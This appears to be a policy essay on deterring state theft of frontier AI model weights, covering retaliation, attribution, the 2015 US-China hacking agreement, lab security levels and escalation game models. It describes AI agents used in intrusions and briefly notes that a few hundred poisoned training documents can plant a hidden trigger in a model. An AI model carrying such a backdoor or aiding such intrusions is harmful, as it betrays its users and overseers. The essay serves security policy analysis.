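Punishing the state that stole the weights would not recover them. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) consider a scenario in which a foreign state steals a powerful American model, probably with an insider's help. They conclude that Washington would have few options afterwards, because nobody can "unrelease" the weights, and that it might need the cooperation of everyone who held a copy. They would put most of the government's effort into preventing the theft, for example by locking down the data centre or disrupting the attacker's hacking operations.

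If retaliation cannot undo the theft, its main purpose is to discourage the next one. That benefit is uncertain and comes later, while retaliating hurts the victim at once, through lost exports or a cancelled summit. A thief who understands this may expect little response beyond angry speeches.

American policy on Chinese commercial hacking gave some reason to doubt that a threat of retaliation would be carried out. The US Treasury has had rules for imposing sanctions over malicious hacking since April 2015. Goldsmith and Williams noted in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018) that Washington had used sanctions over hacking by Iran, North Korea and Russia. But it had threatened China with sanctions for more than three years without imposing any for commercial theft. In December 2018 the Trump administration considered adding financial sanctions to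 new criminal charges, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks.

Goldsmith and Williams think that publicising a theft and then doing little can be worse than keeping quiet, because it shows other states that the victim cannot or will not retaliate. Secret retaliation, such as supplying doctored chips like those the CIA reportedly supplied to Line X, might hurt one thief but would not deter anyone who had not heard about it.

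Still, a government that lost a frontier model would have an unusually good reason to deter the next theft. Anthropic had a successor to Mythos Preview within six months, so a thief who went unpunished could soon steal a better model. A law that imposed sanctions automatically unless the president publicly waived them would also make the government more likely to carry out its threat. But legislatures are unlikely to make a very damaging punishment automatic, so such a law would work best for moderate threats.

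### Catching and identifying the thief

In the example, the thief has a 58 percent chance of never being identified, and AI may increase that chance. Even a victim that identifies the thief may decide not to retaliate.

Investigators rarely find conclusive proof of who carried out an intrusion. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report on Chinese hacking by the security company FireEye, explains that the company's analysts collect small clues over a long time. They look at the tools a group uses, the language settings in its software, the hours its hackers work and the kinds of victim they choose. An AI agent can work at any hour and write new tools for each operation, so some of these clues should become less useful.

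American developers sometimes catch criminals and spies misusing their models and report it, but Lee (2026) says in *Dark models* that the companies behind Chinese models do not. Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no record with any developer. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) describes a Chinese attacker who combined about twenty AI models, each with its own job, in a series of real intrusions. Outsiders know about the intrusions because the attacker used Anthropic's models.

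Lee's main example is an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July 2026. According to the Israeli security company Dream, up to eight AI agents worked over four days, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream could not tell which model the attackers had used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not name a culprit, so although Taiwan had detected the theft and could describe it in detail, it had nobody to punish publicly.

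Exposure may also harm hackers less than it once did. Lawfare reported in August 2026 that the hacking group SilkParasite used AI to program faster and build more kinds of malicious software, so that losing one would matter less. Publishing the details of its tools would once have set the group back significantly, but now it could replace them fairly quickly. The US government also had no systematic way, as of February 2026, to tell whether a cyberattack depended on new AI capabilities or on ordinary methods (CNAS 2026).

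Attribution is still possible. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to a Chinese contractor group, and Lee reports that officials traced the group's work to a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. But the group had operated from May 2018 until June 2026. If officials took nearly as long to act against a model thief, the stolen model would be far out of date by then.

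Weight theft should be easier to attribute than most hacking, because few governments have both the skill to steal a frontier model and the chips to make much use of it. The US government might be fairly sure who was responsible even if it could not say which software the thief had used. But a short list of suspects is weak evidence for a punishment that allies would be expected to join. The thief might also hope that the victim would use any remaining doubt as an excuse to do nothing.

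### The agreement of September 2015

The closest thing to a test of such a threat is the American campaign against Chinese commercial hacking. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing companies' secrets, the first such charges against a foreign government's personnel. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people involved in serious hacking. That summer, news outlets reported that his administration was preparing sanctions against China. A week before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, Obama said the coming measures would show that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

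On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give companies a competitive advantage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and help each other investigate cybercrime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* judged that the threat of sanctions seemed to have worked, but said China might only have wanted to protect the summit.

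The number of intrusions did fall. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests, and 182 of those break-ins hit American organisations. The monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that some Obama officials took the fall as proof that their mixture of charges, sanctions and diplomacy was working.

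The timing of the decline does not fit the agreement well, because FireEye found that it began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West*, which presents FireEye's findings, says that Chinese operations had fallen from more than 60 in 2013 to just over 30 by early 2015. About half the fall therefore came before Obama's sanctions order. The start of the decline does fit the timing of the charges against the army officers, so American pressure could have mattered even if the agreement did not.

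Xi was also changing how China's hackers worked. He was centralising control of the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain. Some state hackers had been working for hire on the side, and a few of the groups that attacked American companies were attacking Chinese ones too. The Cipher Brief concludes that China agreed to give up operations it no longer wanted. American pressure and Xi's reforms both increased in 2014, so their effects are very hard to separate.

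Part of the fall may not have been real. FireEye could see only activity on the networks it monitored, and a sceptic quoted in The Christian Science Monitor called its sample small. Goldsmith and Williams attribute the apparent slowdown partly to hackers getting better at hiding and partly to Xi's crackdown on unauthorised hacking. Segal writes in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* that the hackers may also have changed targets, because the security company Kaspersky reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries had nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016.

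There is some evidence that the agreement itself had an effect. A FireEye analyst conceded in Lawfare that the company might have missed stealthier groups, but he also cited an internal study that found a dramatic drop in the hacking of Western companies that did genetic research after September 2015. This finding is narrower than the overall count, and Xi's reforms do not obviously explain the timing of the drop.

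The hacking never stopped completely. Between the agreement and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 Chinese groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One was collecting files about navigation software at an American technology company. FireEye noted that navigation technology has both military and commercial uses, so nobody could say whether stealing it broke the agreement without knowing who would use it. Model weights would raise the same difficulty. Goldsmith and Williams doubt that the two governments ever agreed on what the agreement's phrase about competitive advantage meant.

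By 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had broken its promise. Rob Joyce, then a senior NSA official, said in November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, according to The Washington Times (2018). The next month, Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that two men linked to the Ministry of State Security had violated China's commitment. Prosecutors accused the pair of breaking into firms that manage other companies' data and using that access to reach clients in at least a dozen countries.

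PBS's *Chinese hackers could face U.S. criminal charges says DOJ official* (2015) reports that in November 2015 a senior Justice Department official warned that the United States could consider charges or sanctions if China broke the agreement. By the end of 2018, the United States had brought charges, which had few drawbacks for Washington, but had not imposed sanctions.

The 2015 episode is therefore modest evidence that a threat can work for a time against thefts the other side does not value highly. The Cipher Brief mentions Chinese hackers who had once targeted American fast-food recipes, which China could stop stealing at little loss. A fall in the number of intrusions would also do little to reassure an AI company, because a country could give up nine-tenths of its hacking and still copy the one model it wanted.

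Ferren, Segal and Doshi conclude in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 study, that American efforts to deter Chinese cyberattacks have not changed China's behaviour. They focus mainly on hackers who hide in power, water and telephone networks, not on theft. They still want Washington to prepare sanctions and export controls as punishment, but they also want it to invest heavily in defence.

### How much China wants American models

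Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that he remembered the optimism around the Obama–Xi meeting. He now hears less hope that any principle will restrain China. He thinks the Chinese Communist Party treats hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology, along with buying data and recruiting specialists.

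But Lohn does not think China wants American AI regardless of the consequences. Chinese companies mostly compete to spread cheap models that are good enough, while American companies compete to build the most capable one. China blocks American AI services, and as of April it had not bought the American chips that Washington had recently allowed it to buy. It also has reason to distrust a foreign model, since researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger. These doubts lower V, at least for a model that would run important Chinese systems. They matter less if China wants the model only for hacking.

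Lohn thinks the motive to steal is growing, partly because American companies now withhold some of their best models. When he testified, China could not test Mythos Preview, so it would have to steal the model to learn the model's capabilities. Anthropic also had a list of thousands of unfixed software flaws. A spy might steal only that list, and a threat to retaliate for stolen weights alone would not cover that theft.

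*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He did not accuse anyone of using them against China, but a spy chief who considers a rival's model a danger to his country's infrastructure has an obvious reason to want a copy, if only to prepare a defence.

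### Making the theft harder

In the formula, halving a theft's chance of success halves the punishment the victim has to threaten. RAND's five security levels are the usual measure of how hard a theft would be. Each level describes the attackers a company could probably keep out.

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
4. The world's leading hacking organisations, such as major intelligence services, in most of their standard operations.
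5. The very best of those organisations, in most of the operations they treat as a top priority.

Some governments would surely make stealing a frontier model a top priority, so only level five is meant for this threat. The leading laboratories are about two levels short. The Financial Times's sources put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary on the laboratories' defences, places frontier companies at roughly that level.

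Some of their measures are better than that. According to the same commentary, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on certain machines, which is a measure from RAND's level four. It also limits how fast data can leave its network, although level four would require the hardware to enforce the limit. But on the day Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a group of unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. They could use the model but did not get the weights. The lapse suggests that a spy might find an easier way in than through the company's main defences.

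The companies' promises do not guarantee that security will improve quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that their safety frameworks had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. *AI companies aren't planning to secure* criticises an earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework, which recommended but did not require roughly level four security, and only once AI research needed almost no people. By then the weights might be worth many times more to a thief.

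Reaching the higher security levels is slow and expensive. Arnold says secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. Researchers may also resist rules that make their work harder, which is why *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests protecting the riskiest internal models first. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Lohn wants Congress to require AI companies to prove they have good security before it gives them further help with energy, finance or regulation.

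Some security improvements are much cheaper. In a survey reported by Cybersecurity Dive in September 2026, experts expected basic security failures to be the biggest cause of problems such as weight theft. Lohn blames most major past intrusions on lapses like default passwords and unencrypted data. Fixing these lapses would force a determined intelligence service to use its better methods, which it may prefer to save, but would not keep it out.

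Better security can also make detection more likely, for instance by slowing down the copying. Suppose new defences cut p from 0.5 to 0.25 and raise d from 0.6 to 0.8. The punishment in the example then has to exceed only about 89, compared with 238 before. The smaller threat can be more believable, because carrying it out would probably harm the victim less.

### Making a stolen copy less useful

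A defender can also reduce V by limiting what a rival gains from having a powerful model. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose something close to this in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper. They want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever country builds it first. Many people expect that country to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons.

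The strategy draws on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The best known was that each side built missile forces that could survive a surprise attack, which left the other with less to gain from launching one. Similarly, a state has less reason to steal a model to use in an attack if it expects the victim to survive and keep fighting.

Frelinger and Mueller write about AI-fuelled conflict in general, not theft, but the same preparations would help against a thief. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy, and Mazarr includes resilience in his alternative to threats of preventive war. Project Glasswing was a small practical example, because a stolen copy of Mythos Preview could no longer exploit the flaws that defenders had fixed.

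Unlike secrecy, resilience still helps after the weights have been stolen. It also protects against a rival that builds an equally good model without stealing. But it reduces only the military part of V. Making American power stations harder to hack would not reduce the model's value to a thief who wanted it to speed up his own research or help his country's companies.

### What a threat can add

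A government can announce a threat quickly, whereas level five security may be years away. Until the laboratories are better protected, a believable threat of moderate punishment could put off some thieves with little effort. Even level five would not keep out everyone. If good security cut p to 0.1 but the weights were worth 1,000, the thief would still expect to gain 100, and C would have to exceed 476 to deter the theft. That is a large punishment, but a fifth of the 2,381 needed when p was 0.5.

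Threats are more useful for influencing what a thief does after the theft than for preventing it. Once the weights are stolen, the laboratory's security cannot stop the thief from selling them, publishing them or using them in an attack. The victim can still threaten to punish each of those acts, and it has more reason to carry out the threat because the harm has not happened yet. Similarly, after the NSA's tools leaked, governments punished the attacks that used them and not the original theft. An attack or a public release would also be easier to detect than secret copying, although the victim might still struggle to prove who was responsible.

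A government could also threaten the companies that would profit. In 2015 the United States considered sanctions aimed partly at Chinese firms that benefited from stolen secrets. An AI company with customers around the world has more to lose from frozen assets than an intelligence service, and it might refuse to run a model it knew was stolen. Such a threat would not help if a government stole the weights for its own military, which has no foreign customers to lose.

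## Would such a threat make conflict more likely?

A threat to answer weight theft with expulsions or sanctions would add little to the risk of war. The risk would grow if the victim threatened something harsher, blamed the wrong state, or faced a rival so afraid of falling behind that it would attack data centres once it could no longer steal from them. But a government with no policy might react more violently to a large theft than one that had thought about it beforehand.

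The *AI 2027* scenario describes a plausible way for a failed response to theft to leave both countries worse off. After China steals the American model, the president orders cyberattacks on the leading Chinese developer. They do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks, and both countries then move forces around Taiwan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the same scenario to warn instead that a leak of weights sets off a sprint to copy the model and scale it up. The scenario is fiction and cannot show how likely any of this is.

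### From a threat to a conflict

A leader who announces a red line and then does nothing when someone crosses it suffers political damage at home, which political scientists call "audience costs." The prospect of this damage helps make a threat believable, but the leader still faces it if he later finds that carrying out the threat would be foolish. After SolarWinds, Senator Durbin could retreat from his talk of war within a day because he had promised nothing. A president who had declared weight theft a hostile act would find it harder to retreat, especially if the public learned of the theft from a newspaper.

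The accused government would also find it hard to back down publicly. It will almost certainly have denied the theft, so it cannot delete the stolen weights under pressure without admitting that it lied. Under the tolerance norm, a denial lets both sides avoid a confrontation, but a red line makes it harder for the victim to let the matter drop.

A government that has promised to punish a theft will also want to name a culprit quickly, and it may name the wrong one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which players acted as the president's most senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran it four times with different players, who did not know at first where the attack came from and had to find out before they could settle on an international response. The Hugging Face break-in was a small real example of this problem, because for nine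 days not even OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

If investigators are 80 percent sure each time they accuse a state, one accusation in five will be wrong on average. The innocent state would regard the punishment as unprovoked and might retaliate. The state whose weights were stolen can lift sanctions if it discovers a mistake, but it can't easily make up for destroying a data centre.

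Even a correctly aimed response could look like a larger attack than it was. Suppose American hackers entered Chinese computers to delete a stolen model. The same computers would probably hold China's own models, so an engineer who found the intruders could not tell whether they had come to delete one file or destroy years of work. The stolen model might be hard to separate from China's own anyway, if the thief had already trained it further or used its answers to train new models. China might then respond as if its whole AI programme were under attack.

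Lawful economic measures can have a similar effect. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a session of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the governments and companies racing to build advanced AI. About an hour in, the American team cut off all chip exports to China to slow its AI development. The moderator told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are.

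### How readily people escalate

Studies of cyber operations are more reassuring. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) ran a survey experiment in which Americans read about attacks carried out by different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack, even when they thought it as serious as a conventional one. Schneider also reviewed crisis games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016, and found that players seldom escalated in response to cyberattacks.

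Copying a model does less visible harm than the attacks in these studies, so people should be less inclined to escalate over it. But a government that draws a red line means to weaken this restraint, by telling the public in advance that one kind of hacking is different from the rest. The studies do not show how people would react after hearing this from their government for years. The participants also did not have to consider whether a rival had just gained a technology that might decide the rivalry.

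Players who do consider this sometimes behave more aggressively. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that over many sessions, the developers of Intelligence Rising have seen players who think their government is falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has been growing.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar finding from another series of RAND exercises, on the development of AGI. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had to act. Those who believed the first country to get AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

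These results are weak evidence of how often real governments would use force, because nobody dies in a game and its designers decide which moves count as dangerous. They do suggest that leaders are more likely to escalate out of fear of permanent inferiority than in response to theft. A weight theft would be much more dangerous if it made the victim fear permanent inferiority.

### What a clear line might prevent

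Some wars begin because one side misjudges what the other will tolerate. Sarah Kreps argues in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the arrival of AGI is less dangerous than the long, uncertain period before it, when governments have to guess at their rivals' capabilities and intentions. She recommends faster and more open development, not red lines, but the same reasoning supports telling a rival in advance what would provoke a harsh response.

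China could reasonably misjudge how the United States would respond to a theft of model weights. The United States answered the distillation campaigns mostly with warnings, so a Chinese intelligence service might expect a theft to lead to only a few expulsions. If American leaders would respond far more harshly, the two countries could end up in a crisis that neither wanted. The United States would correct the mistake by stating clearly beforehand how it would respond.

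A government without a policy would also have to make one just after learning of the theft, when it might not know who was responsible and some officials would be arguing that every hour counted. Predd and colleagues' exercises suggest that officials in this position might skip the usual checks. A plan written in advance could, for instance, forbid attacks on foreign data centres without evidence that the thief was preparing to use the model for an attack.

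Most of this benefit comes from having a plan, though, not from announcing it. A secret plan restrains officials just as well, and the president faces no public backlash for abandoning it. The government needs to communicate only to correct the rival's mistaken expectations, and a private warning can do that. Such a warning seems better than a speech, as long as the rival believes it. Its main weakness is that a president can back down from a private threat with little political damage, and the rival knows this.

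The two governments could deliver such warnings through the AI dialogue and the incident channel they agreed on in September 2026. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and so less likely to escalate by accident. These measures involve no verification or enforcement and would not change which country was ahead.

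If someone stole an American company's model, U.S. officials could use the channel to ask China for an explanation before accusing it in public. China could deny involvement or privately promise to delete the stolen copy, though the United States could not check that it had. Even so, a few days of private talks would give investigators time to find out whether China was responsible.

### If a rival can no longer steal

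Some arguments about AI rivalry imply that tolerating theft helps to keep the peace, because a state that can copy its rival's model has less reason to attack that rival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) contains the clearest version of this reasoning. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know it. Rivals would then see the leading state's project as a threat to their survival that justified both espionage and military intervention. They could keep pace if the espionage worked, but if it failed they might strike the leader's data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited.

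IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also focuses on the gap in AI between the two countries. A state with a large enough lead could use its AI to interfere with its rival's AI development and build up a decisive economic and eventually military advantage. China has less to fear while its own models are nearly as good, and stealing weights is one way to keep them that way.

Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers the same choice from the American side in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for CNAS (2026). He wants Washington to plan for extreme measures, including air strikes on Chinese data centres, in case China is about to reach AGI first. According to a French news report, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to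 war. He also lists stealing the Chinese technology as an option. Stokes therefore treats theft as a milder alternative to bombing, and a Chinese analyst could reason the same way.

Whether a rival that gives up stealing would turn to sabotage depends on how much it fears staying behind. In an example with invented numbers, the rival can wait, steal or sabotage, and each option harms it to some degree. Sabotage does it 100 units of harm, mostly through retaliation. A theft has an even chance of working, and if it works the rival is no longer behind. The expected punishment for stealing is 5 units without a special threat and 50 with a believable one. The expected harm from stealing is therefore half the harm from waiting, plus the punishment.

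| Option | Cost to a mildly worried rival | Cost to a frightened rival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 150 |
| Steal, with no special threat | 25 | 80 |
| Steal, despite a believable threat | 70 | 125 |
| Sabotage | 100 | 100 |

Without the threat, stealing is the best option for either rival. The threat persuades the mildly worried rival to wait, but that rival was never very dangerous. It makes matters worse with the frightened rival, the dangerous one, who turns to sabotage instead. Better security can also push the frightened rival to sabotage. If it cut the chance of a successful theft to one in ten, stealing would mean a loss of 140 for that rival even without a threat, so sabotage would again be the best option.

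The victim can also change the other numbers. Clark's AI research newsletter, *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND recommendation to spread AI development across "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that an attacker cannot stop it by destroying a few sites. If this raised the frightened rival's loss from choosing sabotage from 100 to 160, the rival would go back to stealing despite the threat. Reassurance might work better. If it lowered the rival's loss from waiting from 150 to 90, the rival would wait, since its loss from stealing despite the threat would be 95.

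Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists reassurance alongside defence and punishment as a way to avert attacks on AGI projects. His examples include transparency and agreements to share technology. Mazarr also relies partly on assurance.

Theft may not keep the peace. A single stolen model does not keep a rival level with the owner for long, so the rival would have to steal repeatedly and the owner would have to keep failing to stop it. No government is likely to accept such an arrangement knowingly, even if it is safer than the alternative.

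Stealing a model might also alarm the government that stole it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that leaders with no concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. A government that ran its rival's secret model would have concrete evidence either way. It could relax if the model turned out to be ordinary, but if the model was doing most of the rival's research, the government might decide that it had to act before the next version.

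James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a reason to think peace doesn't depend on theft. He argues that AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or defend perfectly against them. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep their controls off computer networks, and the attacker could never test its plan in real conditions. A country with nuclear weapons would therefore be safe from invasion even if its AI was far behind. Stokes's report adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might be difficult.

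If Fearon is right, a Chinese government that could not steal American models would have little reason to start a war over them. But its leaders would have to agree with him. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do, whether or not they are correct, and a frightened government might attack before it learned whether its fears were justified.

### Root's game model

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the incentive for sabotage between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither acts against the other than if both do. In Root's model, the economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate. But if they play only once, the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other, because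 neither can gain by changing only its own choice.

Some invented payoffs show why two countries might sabotage each other even though both would do better by holding back. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both sabotage, each gets 1. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. A country therefore gets more by sabotaging whatever its rival does, 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 1 instead of nothing if the rival sabotages. So both sabotage, and each gets 1.

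Root then adds repeated rounds of play, the possibility of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish a cheat in the next round. Repetition may help less in a race that one side could win for good.

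Katzke and Futerman reach a different result because they think winning is worth less. In their game, each country chooses between racing to superintelligence and holding back, and the winner of a race might lose control of what it built. In the payoffs above, this risk is like lowering the 4 to 2. Each country then prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, but not otherwise. They call this a trust dilemma and think reliable inspections could solve it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country.

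The results of these models follow from payoffs that nobody has measured, so they are not evidence about what governments do. The models help show that the disagreement is mostly about how much a country would gain by getting ahead alone. Root's own model gives more hopeful results when he includes dangers that build up for everyone, such as accidents, misuse and the spread of AI to more countries. These dangers could give both governments a reason to cooperate against proliferation, and a mutual promise not to steal weights would fit that purpose.

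A threat against theft alone would not help in the one-shot game, because it would leave the rewards for sabotage unchanged. The threat would have to cover sabotage too, and in the example the expected punishment would have to be more than 1 to make holding back the better choice. If a saboteur had the same 21 percent chance of being punished as the thief in the previous section, the punishment itself would have to exceed about 4.8, which is more than the saboteur could gain. Sabotage is easier to notice than copying, so the required punishment might be lower.

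### When the victim has just lost a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that the leader may be a greater worry than a rival that is behind. They examined three scenarios for preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. They think war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state is relatively more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

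A state that already has AGI knows that it works and can use it in a war, whereas a state without it would have to attack a stronger opponent to prevent something that might never happen.

This result complicates the claim that theft helps prevent conflict. A successful theft gives the thief less reason to attack the owner, but it gives the owner a new reason to attack the thief. If monopolists are the more dangerous party, the second effect could matter more. However, Burdette and Demelash compared motives for preventive attack and did not try to measure the effect of a theft. A leader who discovers that the weights have been stolen has already lost part of the monopoly and may not be able to restore it by force.

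According to the passages Clark quotes, a government's decision to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well force would work, what losses it would bring, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. For a government that has just lost its monopoly, some of these factors favor attacking and others do not.

The shift in power would look alarming, but it would usually leave the owner roughly equal to the thief rather than defeated, unless the thief could use the stolen model to overtake the owner. In the RAND analysis, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first. A leader with those expectations would find it hardest to accept losing the monopoly.

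Force would be a poor way to destroy the stolen weights, because the thief could hide spare copies anywhere. Bombing a large data centre would be more effective, because it would reduce the number of copies the thief could run, even if every stored copy survived. But the thief could have one copy running within days and would then gather hardware for thousands, so the owner would feel pressure to strike early, when investigators would know least about who was responsible for the theft.

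A war over stolen weights would be enormously destructive if the thief had nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that the United States and China would be very unlikely to go to war with each other to stop activity that looked harmless, but that they might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative was to let the rival gain a decisive advantage. They would be most likely to do so if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself at great speed, which a theft alone would not usually suggest.

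A red line could also make leaders more likely to think that conflict was inevitable. A government that had spent years calling weight theft a hostile act would find it natural to conclude, after a theft, that the thief meant to attack. Without that declaration, it might think the thief was afraid of being left behind.

The nearest precedent is mildly encouraging, because Truman rejected preventive war after the United States lost its atomic monopoly. China can already destroy American cities, so an American president considering an attack over a stolen model would have a stronger reason for restraint than Truman had.

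No country has such a monopoly in 2026, so a government that lost a frontier model today would lose only a lead of some months. It could therefore threaten penalties short of force for the theft itself, and threaten force only in response to an attack carried out with the stolen model. This would weaken deterrence very little, because few thieves would believe anyone would start a war with a nuclear power over a copied file.
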